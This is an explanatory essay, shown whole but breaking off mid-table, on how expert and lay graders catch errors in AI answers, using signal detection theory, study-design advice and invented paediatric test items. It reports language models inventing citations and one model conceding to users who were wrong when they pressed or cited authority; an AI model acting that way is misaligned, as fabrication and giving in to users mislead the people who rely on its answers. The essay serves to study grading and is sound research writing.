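A professional format doesn't seem to fool experts when the content contradicts what their field accepts. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, built two custom versions of ChatGPT, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics. Each drew on ten papers from viXra, a repository for fringe theories whose contributors can usually write in standard scientific style. The researchers told the chatbots to treat these papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work.

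The resulting answers were fluent and detailed, but two physicists gave them zero or near-zero marks. For example, one chatbot wrote that the fine-structure constant can be expressed through the Madelung constant, which comes from the physics of crystals. Both physicists gave this answer 0 out of 10, and gave ordinary ChatGPT's answer to the same question 7 and 8. The physicists had written the questions and chosen the fringe papers, so they weren't judging blind. The researchers saw no reason why the answers wouldn't convince non-specialists, but they didn't test this.

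Citations are harder to judge, because an expert can know physics without knowing whether a page number is right. The best evidence comes from *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, in which only one of ten experts set out to check the citations. The ten were scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. In a two-hour session, they read the AI's answers for the first time and said aloud what was wrong with them. They then went through the answers again with a list of 34 questions about specific kinds of error.

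| Kind of error | Experts who noticed it unprompted | Experts who found it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Getting details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Inventing page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Inventing citation information | 1 | 8 |

(The study's text names only five experts who found invented citations with the list, not eight.)

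All of the experts compared the answers with their papers, and they were strict about numbers and equations. One noticed a bad citation only because the mistake was in the expert's own name. The researchers suspect that the others didn't know how often language models invent references, or didn't want to spend limited time checking them. So the experts may have missed bad citations because they never looked at them closely, not because the citations looked right.

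The study was very small, with ten people from one institution grading one modest open-source model. It included no non-experts, who might have ignored the citations too, and it didn't report what share of the wrong citations each expert missed. Some of the improvement with the list may also have come from reading the answers a second time. The study does suggest that experts can be much worse at finding bad citations than at finding other errors, and that a reminder helps, although the experts found the list tiring.

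The same study is somewhat reassuring about omissions, since all ten experts noticed without prompting that answers were incomplete. They had the answers in front of them and had written the papers, so they knew exactly what should have been there. A grader with a less clear idea of the full answer may notice fewer omissions.

### At the edge of competence

An expert who fills a gap in an answer or fixes on a familiar solution has the knowledge she needs but fails to use it. More time or a second reading might help her catch the error. It wouldn't help at the edge of her competence, where she recognises the words but doesn't know enough to test the claim.

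A test that Collins and colleagues gave several chatbots shows how this could happen. They asked the chatbots to write up an impossible discovery, in which the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbiting a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two of the chatbots pointed out that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None mentioned that LIGO couldn't have identified such a pair anyway, because the signal's frequency would be too low for the set of patterns LIGO compares signals against.

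An astronomer who studies ordinary stars, asked to grade one of these write-ups, would probably know the mass limit for neutron stars. She would understand every word about the detection but might not know which frequencies LIGO can match. If she finds and corrects the neutron star's mass, she may even become more confident in the rest. A layperson would at least know that she couldn't judge the write-up.

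*The Curse of Expertise* (2016) helps explain why the astronomer might not notice her own limits. People with more education judged fairly accurately how well they could explain merely familiar topics, but they overrated themselves on topics related to their college major and were surprised by how little they could explain when they tried. The researchers attributed this to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten. The adult physician who studied paediatrics twenty years ago is in much the same position. Like the foil experiments, though, the study didn't test whether such people accept wrong answers.

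People discovered what they had forgotten only when they tried to give a full explanation. Before giving a verdict, a grader could check herself the same way by writing one or two sentences on how she would test the main claim. If she can't, she should pass the answer to someone else.

### A checklist for finding likely blind spots

An expert-specific blind spot is a kind of error that experts miss at least as often as non-experts do, or far more often than they miss other errors. The list below can be used to find candidates to test, preferably with the help of a specialist and someone who has seen many of the model's real mistakes. In the example, general paediatricians grade invented replies to parents of feverish babies. Each reply should contain only one error, so that a grader who rejects it for the right reason must have found that error.

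1. Which facts have a close neighbour that would look just as natural? Swap one for the other. The reply could tell parents that only babies under three weeks need emergency care for a fever, when the limit is three months. Paediatricians should catch this more often than parents do, but probably not every time.
2. What would a specialist never bother to spell out? Leave it out. The reply could send the baby to hospital "if there is a fever" without giving a temperature. Parents might notice this more often than paediatricians, especially if the graders score completeness after putting the reply away.
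3. Which cases look typical except for one detail? Write a question about an eight-month-old with every sign of a cold, and mention in the last line that the baby has become hard to wake. The reply gives good advice about colds and ignores the last line.
4. When is the standard advice only second best? The reply could tell the parent of a ten-week-old with a temperature of 38.6 °C to ring the family doctor that day. This is reasonable for many feverish children but too slow for this one. Advice to wait a week would be a poor test, because experts are good at rejecting blunders.
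5. What do specialists normally take on trust? Write a reply with sound advice and support it with an article that doesn't exist, from a journal that does. Paediatricians and parents will probably both miss it unless someone asks them to check.
6. Where does the specialist's own knowledge run out? Ask about a baby with a rare metabolic disorder. The reply rightly sends the family to hospital but gives a wrong instruction about feeding on the way. A general paediatrician may know all the terms and still be unable to judge the instruction. Ask her how she would check it.
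7. Does the prediction hold? Mix these replies with sound ones and with plain errors of fact, keep the wrong replies about as rare as they are in real work, and give them all to some paediatricians and some parents. Ask everyone to mark what is wrong, since a grader can reject a bad reply for a bad reason. Cross off any item that the paediatricians catch more often than the parents do and about as often as they catch the plain errors.

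## Separating the ability to spot errors from the readiness to reject

Once the paediatricians and parents have graded the mixed replies, the employer will know the share of sound replies each grader accepted, *H*, and the share of wrong replies she accepted, *F*. Signal detection theory turns these shares into separate measures of discrimination and acceptance threshold. Researchers have applied it to tasks as different as screening luggage and judging news headlines.

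The theory assumes that a grader could place each answer on a scale by how right it seems to her. Correct answers usually seem more right than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap because some wrong answers sound excellent and some correct ones sound odd. The theory also assumes that each group's positions on the scale follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), with the same spread for both groups. The grader chooses a point on the scale and accepts every answer above it.

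Her discrimination, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Her acceptance threshold, *c*, is the position of her chosen point relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive *c* means a strict grader and a negative one a lenient grader. Nobody can observe her impressions, but her two acceptance rates are enough to estimate both numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, gives the usual formulas:

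*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* turns a share back into a position on a bell curve. On a normal curve with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, *z*(*p*) is the point that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of 0, so *z*(0.50) = 0. Similarly, *z*(0.69) is about 0.5, *z*(0.84) about 1 and *z*(0.93) about 1.5. Shares below one half give negative values, so *z*(0.31) is about −0.5. (In a spreadsheet, the function is NORM.S.INV.)

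Here are three invented graders.

| Grader | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Wrong answers caught in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 50 |
| Expert X | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 | 69 |
| Expert Y | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 69 |

For the novice, *d′* is 1 − 0 = 1 and *c* is −(1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. An employer who counted only caught errors would rate the two experts equally, and both well above the novice. But only Y is better than the novice at telling right answers from wrong ones. X catches 19 more wrong answers than the novice and also rejects 15 more correct ones. The novice could get the same results by being stricter, without learning any medicine.

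Overall accuracy doesn't reliably separate the ability to spot errors from the readiness to reject, because it depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If half are wrong, the novice gets 67% of her verdicts right and X gets 69%. If only a tenth are wrong, the novice gets 81% and X still gets 69%, so X looks much worse. If four fifths are wrong, the novice drops to 57% and X looks much better. *Deceptively simple* describes the same problem in lie detection, where someone who judges most statements to be true will score well whenever most of them are. The problem may be small in practice, since *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments and found that accuracy and discrimination were almost perfectly correlated.

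### What a surface cue can change

Suppose a chatbot starts adding reference lists to its answers. The novice's results could change in several ways.

| Effect of the references | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Every answer seems more right | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| The novice checks the content less well | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only wrong answers seem more right | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

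If references make every answer equally more convincing, they have the same effect as a looser threshold for acceptance, and a warning to be stricter could undo it. If they distract a grader from the content, being stricter will only make her reject more correct answers in exchange for accepting fewer wrong ones. An increase in acceptance alone doesn't show which has happened. For example, *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes experiments in which people more often believed trivia claims, such as one about macadamia nuts, when a picture of the subject appeared beside them. The pictures contained no evidence, but we would need separate results for true and false claims to know whether they made people more gullible or less discerning.

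For *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) recorded ten prisoners confessing to crimes, half of which the prisoners had committed. People who only listened believed 70% of the true confessions and 51% of the false ones. People who watched the video believed 57% and 62%. Adding video therefore removed what little ability people had to tell the two apart, but hardly changed their overall readiness to believe a confession.

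Repetition seems to affect both measures. In the first of three experiments in Schmidt and Heck's *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026), 170 people rated how interesting some trivia statements were, then judged whether each statement in a longer list, which included the earlier ones, was true. These are the results for the participants who were told, correctly, that 30% of the listed statements were true.

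| Statements | True ones accepted: new, repeated | False ones accepted: new, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Widely known | 71%, 75% | 15%, 25% |
| Obscure | 42%, 53% | 32%, 42% |

Converting these averages to *d′* shows that repetition made people worse at telling true from false among widely known statements, with *d′* falling from about 1.6 to 1.3. For obscure statements, which they could barely tell apart to begin with, *d′* stayed near 0.3 and only the threshold moved.

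Schmidt and Heck compare two explanations. In one, people search their memory first and rely on familiarity only if they find nothing. In the other, people sometimes judge by familiarity before they consult what they know. Their results favour the second, but they can't rule out the first if people know more about true statements than false ones. Hiring experts as graders would help less under the second explanation, because they would sometimes judge an answer without using their knowledge.

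The clearest example of a shift in threshold alone comes from a language model, not a person. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models conceded to users who disputed their answers. When users appealed to an authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to 56% of those who were right and 5% of those who were wrong. When users persisted, it conceded to 83% and 21%. Its *d′*, which measures how well it distinguished right users from wrong ones, was 1.72 in both cases.

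### Experts and non-experts on both measures

Few studies report discrimination and threshold for both experts and non-experts, and most of those concern images, not text. The table shows three comparisons. A negative threshold means people were inclined to answer yes.

| Question | Who answered | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this cell cancerous? | Undergraduates | 1.45 | −0.07 |
| | Less experienced pathologists | 2.22 | −0.41 |
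| | More experienced pathologists | 2.73 | −0.16 |
| Is this claim about the brain true? | Trainee teachers | 0.74 | −0.46 |
| | Psychology students | 0.99 | −0.31 |
| Is this confession true? | Undergraduates | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| | Police investigators | −0.09 | −0.40 |

In the cell study, *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* (2018), Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues gave 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists the same short training and then showed them hundreds of blood cells one at a time. Like Expert Y, the pathologists had much better discrimination than the undergraduates but no reliable difference in threshold. When participants had one second per image instead of five, discrimination fell reliably only among the undergraduates, though the pathologists' averages fell too.

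Judging claims about the brain is closer to grading. Novak-Geiger (2023), in *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students*, compared 116 psychology students with 648 trainee teachers on 20 facts and 20 popular myths. Both groups accepted about 12 of the facts, but the psychology students accepted fewer myths (6.7 against 8.5). They were slightly better at telling facts from myths and slightly readier to reject statements overall. Their training helped a lot with the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, which 15% of them believed compared with 44% of the trainee teachers, but very little with the myth that students learn better when information suits their "learning type", which 91% and 97% believed. Most of the psychology students were in their first semester, so the study shows the effect of only a little training. Novak-Geiger also left out "don't know" answers, which the psychology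 students gave more often for some of the myths.

The police results come from Kassin and colleagues, whose group averages are converted here to the same scale. Investigators believed about as many true confessions as the undergraduates did (64% and 63%) but far more false ones (67% and 46%). They were also more confident than the undergraduates. Investigators with more years of service were worse at telling true confessions from false ones. The researchers suspect that police training is partly to blame, because it teaches officers to look for surface cues, such as averted eyes and slouching, that don't reveal lies.

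One objection was that investigators rarely see false confessions at work, so they had carried a sensible habit of believing confessions into an artificial test. The researchers therefore told a new group that exactly half of the confessions were false. With that instruction, investigators believed 52% of the confessions instead of 65%, but they were still no better than chance at telling true confessions from false ones. An earlier study of suspects' denials, *He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002), likewise found that training and experience affected only people's response bias.

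Expertise has no consistent effect on thresholds elsewhere. Certified screeners in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* were readier than novices to report a dangerous item (*c* of 0.30 against the novices' 0.47), while experts in *Hip fracture or not?* were slightly less ready than novices to report a fracture. The result can also depend on how researchers measure the threshold. In *Holistic processing of fingerprints by expert forensic examiners*, examiners were stricter than novices on one measure but not on another that accounted for their better discrimination. Expert Y's result also depends on the measure. Her threshold is 0.5 and the novice's is 0 when measured from the peak of the wrong answers, so Y looks stricter, although the two have the same *c*.

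No one appears to have published both measures for experts and non-experts grading finished AI answers. The nearest evidence is on medical advice. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately, the minimum needed to calculate *d′*. An earlier version, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, counted 11 studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. Experts agreed with the AI less often than novices in four of them, and the other seven showed no clear relationship. But experts could agree less often because they are readier to reject advice, better at spotting errors, or both.

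*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that when the AI disagreed with a clinician's first diagnosis, professors accepted its suggestion in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. The professors' greater readiness to reject suggestions may not always have reflected better judgment, because when they did so, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

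### What an acceptance is worth

Even a good grader's acceptance means little if most answers are wrong. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong before grading, the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong is

*w* × *F* / [*w* × *F* + (1 − *w*) × *H*].

The value of *w* varies widely. *HalluScan* (2026) found that small language models got 2.5% of commonsense questions wrong, but 93% of questions designed to trip them up. The language model in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) got about 14% of dermatology questions wrong. The table applies the formula to these rates and to an even split.

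| Wrong before grading | Wrong after the novice accepts | Wrong after X accepts | Wrong after Y accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 14% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 50% | 37% | 31% | 25% |
| 93% | 89% | 86% | 82% |

An answer to one of the trick questions is probably wrong even if Y has approved it. An unread answer to a commonsense question is more likely to be correct than a dermatology answer that Y has checked.

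X's rejections are a poor guide to the model's mistakes. At the dermatology rate, 74% of the answers she rejects are correct, because there are so many correct answers for her to reject by mistake. For Y, the figure is 39%.

The share of wrong answers can also change how readily a grader rejects them. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* compared sessions in which 50% and 20% of the cells were cancerous. When participants received feedback, experts' thresholds moved less than novices'. If the same is true of text, experts' thresholds should also move less when a model improves and its errors become rare, but nobody seems to have tested this.

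### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

Whether a threshold is too strict or too lenient depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose the three graders each judge 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and each false rejection counts as a loss of one unit, perhaps the time a colleague needs to check the answer again. The last three columns show the total loss if each false acceptance counts as 1, 10 or 100 units.

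| Grader | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost at 1 | Cost at 10 | Cost at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 144 | 194 | 644 | 5,144 |
| Expert X | 31 | 279 | 310 | 589 | 3,379 |
| Expert Y | 31 | 63 | 94 | 373 | 3,163 |

Y's errors always do the least harm overall. X is worth choosing over the novice only if a false acceptance does more than about seven times as much harm as a false rejection, and even then it would be simpler to ask the novice to be stricter.

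The best threshold follows from comparing the two risks for each answer. A grader should accept when the expected cost of accepting is lower than the expected cost of rejecting. This is the case when her impression is more typical of a correct answer than of a wrong one by a factor of at least

*β* = (share wrong / share correct) × (cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection).

With two bell curves of equal spread, an impression at a distance *x* above the midpoint favours "correct" by a factor of e to the power *d′x*. The best threshold is therefore

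*c* = ln(*β*) / *d′*.

If a tenth of the answers are wrong and a false acceptance counts as a loss of ten units, *β* is (1/9) × 10, or about 1.1. The best threshold is then about 0.1 for the novice and 0.05 for Y. Y's actual threshold of −0.5 is too lenient, and raising it to 0.05 would cut her total loss from 373 to about 300.

If the answers instead concern feverish babies and a false acceptance carries a penalty of 100 units, *β* rises to about 11. The novice's best threshold is then 2.4, at which she would accept only 3% of the correct answers, so she might as well reject everything. Y's best threshold is 1.2, at which she would accept 42% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. With a penalty this large, a strict grader is useful only if she is also good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

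*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses the same reasoning to define over-reliance on AI as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. It recommends adding true but surprising statements to a test to detect reflexive suspicion. Studies of training need the same check. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a study of a game that teaches people to recognise misinformation, points out that with some selections of posts, the game could appear to work only because players had changed their threshold.

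Explaining the consequences to graders may not be enough if they can also consult an AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people working alone declined to answer 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another. Those who could ask an AI declined much less often, even when people were paid for accuracy. The participants were answering questions rather than grading, but a grader deciding whether to pass an item to a colleague faces a similar choice.

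### Where the simple formulas mislead

The formulas for *d′* and *c* assume that correct and wrong answers vary equally in how right they seem. Wrong answers might well vary more, since some are absurd and others nearly perfect. Suppose their spread is one and a half times that of correct answers. A grader who accepts 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones then has an apparent *d′* of 1.0. If she becomes stricter with no change in skill, she might accept 50% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, which lowers her apparent *d′* to 0.67. If she becomes more lenient, her apparent *d′* rises. An employer could easily mistake either shift for a change in skill.

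It helps if the grader rates her confidence in each answer, say from 1 (certainly wrong) to 6 (certainly correct), instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The employer calculates *H* and *F* as if the grader had accepted only the 6s, then the 5s and 6s, and so on. Plotting each *H* against its *F* gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the grader would perform at each level of strictness. Replotting the points as *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) gives a line whose slope estimates how much more widely wrong answers vary than correct ones.

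The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It would be 0.5 for someone guessing, 0.76 for both the novice and X, and 0.92 for Y. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* (2026) used this area because it doesn't depend on the shape of the curves. It was calculated from ten-point ratings of conspiracy claims.

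Small tests are a more common problem. With ten correct and ten wrong answers per grader, as in the trial for the infection specialist, the standard error of the difference in *d′* between the novice and Y is about 1, as large as the difference itself. With a hundred of each, it falls to about 0.3. Twenty answers are enough to identify a grader who accepts nearly every invented drug, but too few to rank two reasonable graders.

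Small tests also produce rates of 0% and 100%, for which *z* is infinite, as with the specialist who claimed to know all 20 real terms in the foil test. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also recommends, is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5/11, or 95%. But this caps *d′* at a level that depends on the length of the test. A perfect grader gets 3.4 on a test with ten answers of each kind and 5.2 on one with a hundred, so scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable.

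Pooling many graders gives more data, but graders differ from one another and some answers are harder than others. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, argue that averaging verdicts hides this variation and recommend a mixed-effects model, which estimates everything at once. A simple version for comparing experts with novices is

*z*(chance of accepting) = *a* + *b* × correct + *g* × expert + *k* × correct × expert + grader + answer.

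Here "correct" is ½ for a correct answer and −½ for a wrong one, and "expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. The last two terms allow for lenient graders and convincing answers. The novices' *d′* is *b* and their *c* is −*a*. The experts' extra discrimination is *k*, and −*g* is how much stricter they are than novices. If all the experts were like X, *g* would be −0.5 and *k* 0, and if they were all like Y, *g* would be 0 and *k* 1. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* used a model of this kind to reach the conclusion in its title. A fuller version would also let the expert advantage vary from answer to answer.

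That variation matters because a single *d′* can hide a type of error that experts are especially likely to miss. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrong answers contain factual errors and 20 rest on invented citations. Y might accept 16 of the first group and 15 of the second, 31 in all. Her *d′* would then be 2.3 for factual errors but only 0.8 for invented citations. If the novice accepts half of each kind, her *d′* of 1.0 would make her better than Y at telling answers with invented citations from correct ones.

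## Designing a fair comparison of experts and non-experts

To find out whether a cue misleads experts more than non-experts, a researcher has to vary whether the grader is an expert, whether the answer contains the cue, and whether the answer is correct. Researchers call this a crossed design because it includes every combination of the three.

Suppose the cue is clinical wording. The researcher collects 40 answers to questions about feverish babies, half of them wrong, and writes each one in both plain and clinical language without changing the advice. Each grader sees every answer once, in a randomly chosen version. These invented results show the share of answers that parents and paediatricians accept.

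| Grader | Answers | Plain wording | Clinical wording | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Correct | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| Parents | Wrong | 50% | 54% | +4 |
| Paediatricians | Correct | 92% | 94% | +2 |
| Paediatricians | Wrong | 16% | 34% | +18 |

The paediatricians grade more accurately than the parents, giving the right verdict on 88% of the plainly worded answers and 80% of the clinically worded ones, against 65% and 64% for the parents. But clinical wording raises the share of wrong answers that the paediatricians accept by 18 points, and the share that the parents accept by only 4. This 14-point difference, called an interaction, is the evidence that clinical wording affects experts more. The paediatricians accept hardly any more of the correct answers, so the change isn't just general leniency.

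A simpler study could easily miss this. If every answer used clinical wording, the paediatricians would accept 34% of the wrong ones and the parents 54%, and the results would not show that the wording was a particular problem for experts.

Comparing changes in percentage points can mislead when two groups start with very different false-acceptance rates. If a cue lowered everyone's threshold for accepting an answer by half a standard deviation, parents' false acceptances might rise from 50% to 69% and those of an excellent expert from 7% to 16%. The parents would seem twice as susceptible, although the cue had shifted both thresholds equally. The researcher should therefore also test the interaction on the bell-curve scale used for *d′*. The interaction also appears on that scale, where the paediatricians' *d′* falls from 2.4 to 2.0 while the parents' stays at about 0.8.

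### Planted and natural errors

A researcher who plants errors knows where they are and can put the same one into both versions of an answer. But planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. Using models' own errors avoids this problem, but someone has to find them first, and an answer whose errors nobody finds will be counted as correct.

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to see what their expert reviewers would notice. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review*, put eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ had accepted. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two, or a quarter. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported on a trial in which 607 BMJ reviewers were due to receive three papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first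 paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of experiments on peer review, describes a similar trial in which 203 reviewers failed to mention 68% of the major errors in a made-up study of a migraine treatment.

Reviewers don't seem to do better with naturally occurring errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

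All these figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed because, as Boudreau points out, researchers could count only the errors that reviewers mentioned. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who was a reviewer in one BMJ study, recalled in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, offered to look for more, and heard nothing back. Reviewers who missed most of the errors didn't necessarily reach the wrong verdict either. Only 15 of the 203 reviewers of the migraine paper recommended accepting it. The blind-spot checklist's rule of one error per answer avoids this ambiguity.

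Training helped a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the BMJ trial's earlier report, compared reviewers who took a one-day workshop or used a self-taught package with untrained reviewers. On the next paper, the trained groups found 3.0 and 3.1 major errors and the untrained group 2.1. Six months later the trained groups still found more (3.2 and 3.4 against 2.7), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper deserved rejection, so the trial can't show whether they would also have rejected sound papers more often.

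*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) found that reviewers' experience and formal qualifications predicted very little about how editors rated their reviews. The study covered 306 reviewers and 2,856 reviews. Even with all the background information combined, the area under the ROC curve was only 0.52 or 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Reviewers within ten years of finishing their training did slightly better than older colleagues. However, the editors rated overall quality, not the number of errors found, and the journal had already stopped using its worst reviewers, which would make any effect of experience harder to see.

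Two of the peer-review experiments also varied a cue, whether the paper's results were positive. In a 1977 experiment that Boudreau describes, 31% of reviewers noticed a planted contradiction when the results supported the paper's hypothesis, and 71% noticed it when the results went against the hypothesis. There were only 67 reviewers, spread over five versions of the paper, so the gap could be partly due to chance. Science News' *Journal bias* reports a larger experiment in which more than 200 reviewers read papers with five planted errors. They rated an identical methods section more highly when the paper reported a positive finding. Experts are clearly influenced by this cue, but without non-experts for comparison, we can't tell whether they are more influenced by it than anyone else.

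### Questions at the core and the edge of competence

Sorting graders into "experts" and "non-experts" hides how close each question is to a grader's own work. Boudreau and colleagues measured this closeness in a competition for medical research grants. They assigned reviewers to proposals at random and compared each proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. The closest experts scored proposals nearly a point lower than the most distant ones. The proposals' true quality was unknown, so the closest experts may have seen more flaws or may only have been stricter. Applying the same method to AI answers of known correctness could distinguish better error detection from stricter grading.

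The researcher can also test each person as both an expert and a non-expert, as Cantor and Marsh did with biologists and historians. Paediatricians and cardiologists could grade answers from both specialties. If clinical wording misled both groups more in their own field, differences in age, diligence or attitude to AI couldn't easily explain the result, because each grader would be compared with themselves. The study would still need parents or other laypeople, because a cardiologist knows far more about babies than most people do.

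### Time, tools and the source of the answer

Everyone should have the same time limit and tools. If paediatricians can consult a clinical database and parents can't, the study measures the value of the database as well as that of expertise. Allowing everyone to search the web is fair but changes what the study measures, because a parent can look up the rule for young babies in a minute. The best design is to have graders judge one set of answers without tools and another with them, and to record how long each grader takes.

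Graders who distrust AI may reject more answers if they know a model wrote them. In the study by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper found about as many errors as those who did, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0, so the true difference could be close to zero. Hiding the source succeeded for only 73% of reviewers in *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), so researchers should ask graders at the end who or what they thought had written the answers.

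In real work, most graders know they are judging a model's answers. A researcher can measure the effect of knowing this by telling a random half of each group that the answers come from AI and telling the other half nothing. If paediatricians grade more strictly when told but parents do not, some of the apparent effect of expertise is distrust of AI.

### The baseline without AI advice

Researchers often compare how accurate people's decisions are after right and wrong AI advice. That comparison can't show how much harm the wrong advice did. Here are invented results for two groups.

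| Group | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 90% | 55% |
| Experts | 85% | 90% | 55% |

Both groups score 35 points lower after wrong advice than after right advice, so without the "no advice" column, expertise would seem to make no difference. Compared with that baseline, right advice raises the novices' scores by 30 points and wrong advice lowers them by only 5, so most of their gap comes from losing the benefit of right advice. The experts gain only 5 points from right advice and lose 30 from wrong advice, so most of their gap is harm from wrong advice.

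A trial of 44 doctors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had no group that worked without AI advice. One group received error-free advice from ChatGPT on six cases and scored 85%. The other received wrong advice on three of the six and scored 73%. The researchers concluded that wrong advice had made the doctors worse, but even a doctor who ignored it would have lacked the help that the first group got on those three cases. A larger trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that showing doctors estimates of the advice's accuracy raised their scores by 7.6 points. Both of its groups also saw AI advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without any.

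*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 doctors with the opposite gap. The trial had a group without AI, but the researchers didn't control when the model was right. The two groups' scores were almost the same (76% with AI and 74% without), which could mean that the AI had little effect or that gains and losses cancelled out. By contrast, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline.

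Instead of using a separate group, a researcher can ask each person for an answer before showing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends this because it allows comparisons with the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. The first answers also show who abandoned a right answer and who abandoned a wrong one. But when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, the researcher can't tell whether that person relied on the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), switching from a wrong answer to right advice is called "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, so a study should publish the number of people who followed each path. Committing to an answer may also make people defend it, which is a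 reason to prefer a separate group if there are enough participants.

For a grader, the AI's answer is the advice, and the baseline is what she would say if asked the question directly. Suppose 95% of paediatricians, asked directly, would send a feverish ten-week-old to hospital, but 16% of a similar group accept a reply that says to wait. The reply must then have misled at least 11% of the group, who would have answered correctly without it. If only 40% of parents know the rule and half accept the reply, it need not have misled anyone, because all those who accepted it could be parents who didn't know the rule.

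### Setting the correct answer

Some fields have ways to check an answer without asking another expert. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof step by step, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Running a program on test inputs exposes many faults, but the program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Later outcomes, such as a biopsy result, can settle a diagnosis. They are less useful for judging advice, because a feverish baby may recover even if the parents follow wrong advice to wait two days.

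Where none of these is possible, experts who aren't graders in the study have to decide the correct answer. They should have more time and better sources than the graders, and work without seeing one another's verdicts or the graders'. They should write down the reason and source for each verdict. The researcher can then let them discuss their disagreements, and analyse the results with and without the answers they still dispute.

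Planting errors makes this work easier, because the experts only have to confirm that the original answer was sound and that the change made it wrong. It also makes graders' comments easier to score. In the 2004 report by Schroter and colleagues, two raters agreed much more closely on how many planted errors a reviewer found (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on how good the review was (0.65).

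Agreement among experts is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two panels each have three experts, and each expert is wrong about 10% of the answers. The experts on the first panel make their mistakes independently, while those on the second all learned the same outdated rule, which makes them wrong together on 8% of the answers, and make only their remaining mistakes independently.

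| Panel | Each member wrong | All three agree | Wrong when all three agree |
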